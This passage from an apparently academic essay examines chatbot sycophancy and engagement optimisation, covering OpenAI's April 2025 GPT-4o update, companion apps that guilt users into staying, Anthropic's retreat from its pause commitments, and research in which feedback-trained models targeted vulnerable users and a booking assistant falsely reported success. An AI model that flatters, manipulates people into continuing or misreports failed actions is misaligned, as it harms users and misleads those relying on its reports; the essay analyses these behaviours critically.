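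Other online companies had this problem before chatbot developers did. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how Google treated hours spent on YouTube as a sign that viewers were happy. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, said this inadvertently rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who came to believe that other media were lying watched more YouTube. Thomas and Uminsky argue that any metric is a stand-in for what people care about, and that metrics favour the short term because it is easier to measure. A developer can record a click at once, but may wait months for evidence that someone regrets following a chatbot's advice, or never get it.

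### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained of absurd flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer explanation published on 2 May, describes the process step by step.

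OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

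An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.4 higher. With β at 0.1 and flattery again starting at 20 per cent, giving the thumbs signal a tenth of the total weight cuts flattery to about 6 per cent, while giving it half the weight raises flattery to about 40 per cent. The scores are the same in both cases, so an engineer who looked only at the primary signal would still see flattery scored lower than candour.

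Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in the usage test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who chat with each new model, in what the company calls a "vibe check", said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

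Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the same events for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that the winning version, called HH internally, stood out in the usage test because people preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced systematic measures of use in early 2023, which some researchers at the company found hard to understand. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

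The two accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, though the employees' version makes the warning sound much more specific. OpenAI also had a written standard in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which already stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune reported at the time.

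Flattery may explain both the testers' objections to HH and its good results in the usage test. If people came back partly because HH flattered them, the fault itself improved the test results. Including more users would have made the figure more precise without correcting this.

The new thumbs signal can explain only part of the flattery, and it is hard to say how much. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) that had unintended effects. OpenAI changed that message on the Sunday night, before it withdrew the model, and says this removed much of the harm. Internal teams later concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the version OpenAI went back to, a late March one called GG, was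 among the last couple of updates that Altman had called too sycophantic, so whatever made GG flattering was in place before the April update.

### User signals before and after the rollback

Later reporting suggests an earlier source. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes a lasting shift at OpenAI from professional evaluations towards user feedback. ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Schechner, Jin and Hagey report that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices were hardly any better at science or reasoning in internal tests. The versions were popular, though, and engineers kept using the signals for later updates despite warnings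 from some colleagues that overuse could make the model unsafe.

This account comes from unnamed people, and OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to each signal. But the account fits the evidence better than an explanation based only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it can explain why GG was already sycophantic in March.

The harm is difficult to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the people would have become ill anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Still, it casts doubt on OpenAI's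 position that people returning to ChatGPT shows it is useful, because some of the most frequent users may be those it serves worst.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. Outside psychiatrists judged the new model safer, but some users found it cold. That October, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people and declared a "Code Orange". The accompanying memo's goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach, which had significantly increased daily use as measured on its internal dashboards.

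Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A developer that trains its models to climb such a ranking is training them for approval, even if it uses no data from its own customers.

The December memo is the most direct evidence that a commercial need led to an instruction about training, but it doesn't show that the resulting models were more sycophantic. OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.2, had extra safeguards, and admirers of GPT-4o complained that it lacked the old model's warmth. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, it said about 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) put at perhaps 100,000 people. A company can use approval as one of many training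 signals and limit its effects with the others, as OpenAI had done before April 2025. That safeguard depends on the company weighting the signals correctly while its managers want more daily users.

### Training a chatbot for longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with fictional characters, made engagement its explicit target. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company labelled millions of past replies by what the user did next, without using paid raters. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking, rather than stopping or pressing the button for a different reply. The company trained a reward model to predict these labels. For each new message, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

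Irvine and colleagues compared a chatbot without a reward model to the same chatbot with each of three versions of the reward model. They tested each on a separate group of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
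| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These effects on real behaviour are large, but they differ between measures of engagement. The label that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, perhaps because people also prolong a conversation to correct a bad answer. A developer that wants loyal customers therefore has some reason not to maximise conversation length.

The method selected among the chatbot's drafts without changing the chatbot, which limits how far behaviour can move. In the earlier example, a chatbot that flatters 20 per cent of the time would produce at least one flattering draft in four about 59 per cent of the time, so a reward model that always picked flattery could raise the rate to 59 per cent at most. With sixteen drafts the limit would be 97 per cent. Irvine and colleagues called their method a first step towards training the chatbot directly. They did not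 measure what the winning replies contained, so the experiment shows that a reward model can increase use, but not that it does so by flattery. Longer conversations may be close to the purpose of an entertainment app, but that is less plausible for an app that gives medical advice.

### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps write when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for, or ignored the goodbye.

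PolyBuzz's companions did this 59 per cent of the time, Talkie's 57 per cent, Replika's 31 per cent, Character.ai's 26.5 per cent and Chai's 13.5 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. These companies mostly earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to delay users' departures. But the audit could not show why the chatbots replied this way. Clingy characters are common in romantic fiction, and a chatbot that imitates fiction might produce such lines without being trained for engagement. Chai had openly rewarded continued conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of the five that did this, which also complicates the commercial explanation. And one wellness app is weak evidence that a different company structure made the difference.

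In a second study, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the lines keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then let them leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. People who received a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those told that the companion wanted to say one more thing sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Guilt, pressure and a pretend grab of the arm had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

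Ratings collected afterwards gave no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity helped explain the extra time and messages that followed the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all the manipulative farewells, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry people sent a quick rebuke and left. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to go, and many stayed only to be polite. An engagement metric would count all these messages as successes. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so a company that tracked only session length could be losing customers while session length rose.

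### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared small open models before and after training on users' approval, which outsiders could not do with the GPT-4o update or the companion apps. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model on this feedback after each round.

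Within a few rounds, the model's behaviour had worsened. A therapy chatbot began to encourage simulated users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal, because these users rewarded encouragement. A booking assistant reported success when the booking tool failed, which earned a thumbs-up from users who could not see the error. A chatbot that answered political questions agreed with increasingly extreme opinions. Google's larger Gemma-2 models showed similar changes.

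These users were deliberately unrealistic, since real people often give good marks to unwelcome advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with only 2 per cent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to those users and behaved properly with almost everyone else, using clues in their background descriptions to tell them apart. A good average result is therefore not enough reassurance, because a developer could find that its model gives good advice to 98 users in 100 and still have trained it to harm the other two.

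Obvious safeguards helped less than expected. Adding safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy test, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then tried to talk users out of booking. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change, and they showed no difference when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

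These experiments involved no real people, and no large developer trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They are good evidence of what this training does with bad feedback, but almost none of how much bad feedback real users give. The targeting does show one way that users' feedback is riskier than paid raters'. A model normally knows nothing about the rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. A user's messages contain clues about that user, and a chatbot with memory has more of them. OpenAI said that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

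### How much chatbots flatter, and whether people mind

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, but people who ask for personal advice are more likely to want approval of something they did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed a user's actions in more than 11,000 prompts. On average, the models endorsed them 49 per cent more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, such as deceit and forgery.

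The Reddit figure should be read with care because Cheng and colleagues chose posts on which readers had condemned the writer. That choice made the human approval rate zero, so any lenient adviser would have exceeded it. A test that described each quarrel from both sides would separate leniency from flattery, because a flattering model would support whoever was asking. The study was published in March 2026 but covers models of the GPT-4o and Llama-3 generation, so its percentages are a better guide to the chatbots of 2025 than to those on sale at the end of 2026.

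The experiments on people are less likely to become outdated. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Two experiments with imagined conflicts found larger effects. These effects did not clearly depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

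Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more willing to use the model again, even though those replies had made them more stubborn. They also rated the sycophantic replies 9 per cent higher in quality, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. This figure cannot go straight into the formula for the reward gap, because it is a difference in ratings and the formula uses the share of comparisons won. But it shows a preference that training on approval would amplify, and the worked example needed only a modest one.

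These participants reported an intention to return, minutes after a single conversation. OpenAI's usage test recorded actual returns, but HH differed from its rivals in more than its flattery. Because the experiment isolated the flattery, the two results together make a reasonable case that sycophancy can bring people back in the short term. It is much less certain whether sycophancy keeps them for years. OpenAI's most vocal users turned against HH within a weekend, but thousands of others were still choosing GPT-4o every day nearly ten months later.

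## Whether sycophancy counts as institutional corruption

If flattery brings people back, a developer that needs users has a reason to tolerate it. A critic might say that this commercial need has corrupted the training objective, which is strange if taken literally, because theories of institutional corruption are about officials who have duties and institutions that have purposes. A training objective holds no office and has no duties or purpose of its own.

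### What it would mean to corrupt an objective

The simplest reply is that only the company can be corrupt. On this view, OpenAI's thumbs signal was just a tool, and any fault lay with the people who chose it. This fits Thompson's theory, which concerns what people do in official roles, and Ceva and Ferretti's, in which an institution is corrupt only through its members' conduct. It also keeps the blame on people who can answer for it. But a chatbot can give a flattering answer without any employee approving it, so an inquiry into people's conduct alone might miss the training objective, which may be the only place where the company's need for users had a visible effect.

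Alternatively, an objective could be corrupt in a derivative sense, the way a rule can be. On Mitchell's account, a rule is corrupt if improper private gain keeps it in force. A training objective is much like a rule in that staff choose it, it settles millions of cases that nobody examines individually, and it applies until someone changes it. If this is right, two developers could use identical objectives and only one of the objectives would be corrupt, though nobody could tell which from the code alone. One developer might give weight to users' ratings because its staff believe that people rate useful answers highly. The other might know this is false but keep the same weight because managers' bonuses depend on daily use.

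Lessig's image of a magnet beside a compass seems to fit more directly, but only in part. An objective does point a model in a direction, and the commercial signal would be the magnet. But a compass is supposed to track magnetic north, which doesn't move when the needle does, and an objective has no such independent reference. Once OpenAI added the thumbs signal, the new total became the target, and training followed it faithfully. To call that a deviation, a critic needs a standard outside the objective, such as the rule against flattery already in OpenAI's Model Spec. The image also leaves out Lessig's requirement that someone use the influence strategically, and most people who click thumbs up are not trying to steer the model.

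The derivative sense is the most useful because investigators who use it know to ask why a company adopted an objective and why it kept it. It still doesn't settle what the company owed its users.

### Why a developer might owe users loyalty

In Newhouse's theory, only a fiduciary can be institutionally corrupt, and companies ordinarily owe their customers honesty but not loyalty. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants can be fiduciaries for their users. A developer controls how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and these choices affect users' mental health, decisions and time. Users cannot inspect the training data or the tests. The longer they use the assistant, the more they tell it and rely on the developer's judgement.

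Employers have this kind of control over employees without being their fiduciaries, so Lange also requires that the developer has undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in the user's interest, and that the user reasonably relies on this. A trustee gives this undertaking by accepting the office, and Lange thinks a developer gives it through the product's design. An assistant that expresses attention, constancy and concern presents itself as acting for the user, and fiduciary law typically treats such an undertaking as binding even if the contract disclaims it. The undertaking is stronger if the product is built for support or sensitive advice, invites personal disclosures and is meant for long use. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant also qualifies once someone has used it for months and given it personal context.

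The weakest part of this argument is its inference of a promise from an assistant's attentive manner. Good salesmen are attentive too, and customers know they are there to sell. Lange's case is stronger where a developer has stated whose interests its assistant serves, as OpenAI did in the Model Spec. Newhouse also requires that the fiduciary control something belonging to someone else. Newhouse's list includes confidential information, and users share plenty of it, but that more clearly supports a duty to protect their secrets than a duty to give them candid answers.

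If the duty exists, how far a developer breaches it depends on what it optimises. Lange distinguishes three kinds of metric:

- Some signals track user benefit. A developer that optimises for these is doing what loyalty requires.
- Satisfaction ratings track users' interests imperfectly. Relying on them is at first a failure of competence, which comes under a separate duty of care. It can become disloyalty if the developer knows where the ratings go wrong and leaves the fault alone because correcting it would cost engagement.
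- Retention and monetisation metrics tie decisions about users to the developer's own gain. Lange calls this the conflict proper.

A developer in that last position breaches its duty even if no user comes to harm. Lange's example is a trustee who invests trust funds in a venture she personally profits from. She is in breach even if the investment does well, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement made without that interest. For the same reason, a developer that patches a flattering model improves its answers but remains in conflict, since the people who make the next decision will still gain from engagement. The duty allows the developer to profit as long as it does not put its interest in engagement ahead of the user's welfare.

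Lange does not call the breach corruption, but Newhouse's theory connects the two, because a fiduciary that serves its own retention figures at its users' expense has abandoned a purpose it was obliged to pursue. However, a developer that lets retention shape training is disloyal on Lange's account even if its answers get no worse, whereas it is corrupt only if that influence tends to divert it from its purpose.

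### Khan and Pozen's objection

In a well-known predecessor to Lange's proposal, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that such duties would solve the problems of businesses built on surveillance. They also feared that the proposal would make people complacent about these companies' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

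Khan and Pozen's most serious objection concerns divided loyalty, because a company's directors already have duties to its shareholders. In a passage quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), they argue that the information fiduciary model could cure only a small fraction of the problems, and that even that would undercut directors' duties to shareholders, undermine the basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. The legal scholar Tamara Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that the proposal's supporters are vague about how a company could honour both sets of duties.

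Lange replies that the duties apply only to assistants that people use over long periods and come to rely on, not to digital platforms in general, and that they supplement regulation and competition policy. Lange also partly accepts the point about complacency, warning that developers may adopt a few fiduciary measures, declare that they comply and leave the conflict intact.

The narrower scope helps with overreach, because an assistant that someone consults about a divorce is more like a professional adviser than a news feed is. It helps much less with divided loyalty, because a listed company has shareholders whichever product it sells. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to consider users, but no duty to put them first. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore strong against a legal duty of loyalty that courts would enforce against directors. Newhouse's theory needs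 only a moral duty, and the objection is weaker there because a company can wrong its users in ways that its shareholders may legally reward.

### Applying the test to the GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case for the five-question test. Three of the questions are easy to answer. OpenAI claims to serve all of humanity, it depends on attracting users, and it could have acted otherwise, since it withdrew the update within days.

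There is also some evidence of diversion, because good usage figures outweighed the testers' doubts. Thompson's tendency test does not require that anyone at OpenAI preferred growth to candour. A launch procedure that measures return visits but not flattery will tend to pass flattering models, even if the people running it are sincere.

That leaves the question of whether the fault would have occurred without the dependence, and here the charge runs into trouble.

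### A fault that training produces anyway

Training on people's preferences can produce sycophancy in a chatbot that earns no money. Even Lange accepts that this happens wherever developers use RLHF and is "independent of a developer's revenue model". On this reading, sycophancy is a measurement error, because the developer wanted to measure how good an answer was but also measured how pleasant it was to read.

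*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the point more strongly. When a rater picks the better of two answers, that single choice stands for everything the rater values, and most of the detail is lost. The information that remains still favors agreement, because agreement tends to go along with apparent quality. The paper concludes that sycophancy is "not a fixable bug" of this kind of training, and that no amount of extra preference data would remove it.

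More data of the same kind would repeat the same error, but a developer can also change the training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a training method that prevents the model from agreeing with users more than it did at the start. Among the models that meet this limit, the method selects the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

In the earlier example, a chatbot flattered 20 per cent of the time before training and 93.5 per cent afterwards. Such a correction would keep the rate at 20 per cent. If raters compared one answer from each version, only the uncorrected chatbot's answer would flatter in about 75 per cent of comparisons, and raters would choose it in 60 per cent of those. Only the corrected chatbot's answer would flatter in about 1 per cent, and in the rest the two answers would be equally good. Overall, raters would prefer the uncorrected chatbot about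 57 per cent of the time, so a company that releases whichever version wins will keep discarding the correction even though it works.

### A fault that someone decides to keep

The error explains how sycophancy gets into a model, but not why it stays once the developer knows about it and could remove it. When staff leave it in place because removing it would reduce use, the need for users has become the reason for the fault, even if that need had nothing to do with its origin. At that point Lange's failure of competence becomes disloyalty and, on Mitchell's account, a rule with innocent origins can become corrupt.

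AI developers can no longer plausibly claim ignorance of sycophancy. OpenAI published its own account of the problem in May 2025. That December, state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots' sycophantic and delusional outputs, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General. They warned that these outputs had harmed children, the elderly and people with mental illness, as well as people with no earlier vulnerability.

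But knowledge is only one of the conditions. The quick withdrawal of the April update counts somewhat less in OpenAI's favour because users were mocking the chatbot in public, and keeping the update would also have hurt the company. The move to the less validating GPT-5 is better evidence that OpenAI would accept a correction some customers disliked.

OpenAI's next step is harder to judge. Psychiatric Times' *Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025), a commentary that relies largely on New York Times reporting, says that the company relaxed its protections when users found the safer model cold. Its conclusion that OpenAI deliberately made sycophancy the product's core feature goes well beyond the evidence. Preference training produces flattery without anyone intending it, and a chatbot can be warmer without telling people they are right. The memos about daily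 users and user signals show commercial pressure on training, but they do not record anyone rejecting a workable fix.

The April update is therefore best described as an error that a distorted launch procedure made more likely. The procedure plausibly counts as institutional corruption by Thompson's standard, and the flattering model was one of its results. The more serious charge, that OpenAI knowingly kept a fault for the sake of engagement, remains unproved.

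### Users who want agreement

Many users like being agreed with, which suggests another defence. A company that gives adults what they want has not obviously betrayed anyone.

Lange's theory of loyalty also includes a duty of good faith, which limits the grounds on which a developer may change an assistant that people already use. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users. The developer expects to lose engagement, and it announces the change and its reasons beforehand. Lange counts the change as a breach of that duty even though it is not disloyal, because users signed up for an assistant, not for the developer's view of what is good for them. Changes that the law requires, or that protect children or third parties, are exempt.

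This could give an admirer of GPT-4o a complaint against GPT-5. Distinguishing between two kinds of request removes some of the difficulty. If someone asks for encouragement before a job interview, a chatbot that encourages them has done what they asked. But someone who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant wants to know whether it is a good idea. If the chatbot approves because approval scores well, it has not given them what they asked for, however much they enjoy the answer. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were in a similar position, since nobody had told them that the chatbot was inclined to take their side.

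A warning at sign-up would not make such flattery consensual because, as Lange points out, users forget warnings or assume the present conversation is an exception. Sycophancy therefore involves a failure of candour in the conversation as well as any disloyalty in the training. A setting that let people choose blunt or supportive answers would respect both kinds of request, provided the supportive setting did not change the facts. A developer would still sometimes have to decide whether a user really prefers agreement or can no longer see what it is doing to them. Lange would let independent reviewers examine that decision, since a company that profits from one answer should not have the final say.

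### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning his suicide (Fortune, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, which helped bring them, OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". By July 2026 there were about two dozen such claims, and plaintiffs' lawyers told a California judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

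States have sued as well. Florida sued first, in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" in order to increase engagement and subscription revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users and made them dependent.

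OpenAI says it has built protections for young users and will keep improving them. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company is likely to argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the states' suits may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers.

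Illegal conduct can also be institutional corruption, but these suits mostly allege something else. The states rely on consumer-protection laws, so their cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. If the states are right that it did not, the company would be a Fraud in Newhouse's scheme. If the private plaintiffs are right that the product was dangerous, it would be a Fiend. A court could find that OpenAI misled parents without deciding whether a need for users had diverted it from its purpose. It could also clear OpenAI of deception without addressing any of the criticisms Thompson would make of its launch procedure. The private plaintiffs also have to show that ChatGPT caused the harm, which Lange's breach of loyalty does not require.

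Internal documents obtained by investigators may matter more to the question of corruption than court verdicts. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers user engagement, retention, advertising and the internal policies governing the company's models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that it also covers sycophancy. What individual managers knew also matters legally, because Florida's statute allows courts to hold officers personally liable if they directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices, as The Innovation Attorney explains in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

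### Evidence that would separate error from corruption

The two readings make different predictions, and researchers could test some of them without a subpoena.

| What to compare | If sycophancy is only an error | If dependence helps keep it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with different sources of income | Similar rates, given similar training | Higher rates where income depends on return visits |
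| One developer's consumer chatbot and the model it sells to businesses | Similar rates on the same questions | More flattery in the consumer chatbot |
| Fixes that staff proposed | Managers rejected those that made answers worse | Managers rejected those that reduced use |

Lange asserts that sycophancy arises under any revenue model but doesn't compare companies. A fair comparison would be difficult. Advertising and subscriptions both reward return visits, as Florida suggests in its complaint, so it would be more useful to compare companies that rely on either with companies whose income doesn't depend on users coming back. Developers also differ in skill, data and methods. Comparing two products from the same developer removes many of those differences, though the developer may have given them different instructions for good reasons. Equal rates of sycophancy across developers would not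 rule out institutional corruption, since all developers compete for approval on the same public rankings and might all choose not to make the same fix.

Internal records would be more informative if investigators saw both the accepted and the rejected fixes. Suppose a developer's staff proposed twenty changes that each reduced sycophancy without making answers less accurate. If managers adopted nine of the ten that left daily use unchanged but only one of the ten that lowered it, error would be a poor explanation for the pattern. If they adopted most of both groups, a single damaging email about engagement would prove little. Plaintiffs' lawyers have a strong incentive to find that email but no incentive to count the adopted fixes, so a reliable answer would need someone with access to the whole record.

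## Whether weakened safety commitments count as institutional corruption

A manager choosing between a safer model and a more popular one faces commercial pressure. A developer can remove some of that pressure by publishing a safety commitment, which states in advance what it will test, withhold or stop if a model proves dangerous. Staff who later find a danger can then point to the commitment instead of having to win an argument about revenue. On Thompson's account, such a commitment is one of the procedures that protect a company's purpose. A developer that weakens its commitment once it becomes expensive may be corrupting itself, or it may be fixing a commitment that never worked.

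### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the think tank GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

Anthropic built its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) around capability thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could supply neither those safeguards nor an equivalent stopgap, it would withdraw or delete the model. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the company's security was good enough. Anthropic summed this up as a promise not to train or release a model able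 to cause a catastrophe unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update of the rewrite, the company lists the safeguards it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do. A separate and more demanding list contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The exceptions had been widening for some time:

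| Version | When Anthropic promised to hold back | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever the safeguards for a threshold were not ready | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The same | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | For models that could automate AI research, when Anthropic clearly leads or when all its competitors have strong safeguards | Anything else, which Anthropic decides case by case |

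Anthropic put the middle exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund think that many people took the promise to be binding and that the company failed to correct them.

The newest version of Anthropic's safety policy doesn't commit the company to pausing in the situation that matters most. If Anthropic is in a close race and one rival is careless, neither of the policy's conditions for pausing is met, and the company says only that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Close races are normal, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

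Another change concerned a threshold that Anthropic was already approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the danger of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later the company replaced the threshold with a much higher one and stopped promising the affirmative case. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic gave up the obligation more than the analysis. It published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage with the February announcement, and it now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers much of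 what an affirmative case would have covered.

Anthropic had made smaller retreats earlier. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter level of safeguards, it stopped requiring those safeguards to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company that month. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, it argued that the few employees able to steal a model add little to the danger when the main worry is misuse by large numbers of people. But a company that compares each version of its policy only with the last can end up far from where it started through a series of reasonable changes, as the auditors did in Moore and colleagues'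 account of moral seduction.

### The reasons for the rewrite

In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds were much harder to test than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before laboratory trials finished. The company had also hoped that governments would act by the time the thresholds mattered, but they mostly had not. Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for a single company to implement. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

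Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each has a reason not to. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put it more bluntly in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying the company felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

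Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Williams and Freund also disliked it at first, but came to think that admitting a limit is better than leaving in place a promise one will not honour. They describe a perverse incentive in the old policy, since the company has a reason not to admit that a model has reached a threshold if reaching it triggers an expensive pause.

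This is a good argument against the old policy, but it also shows that Anthropic gave up the chance to pause and so show governments it was worried enough to lose money. Governments are unlikely to react the same way to a report in which a developer finds the risk too high and then justifies carrying on.

### Rivals' releases at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

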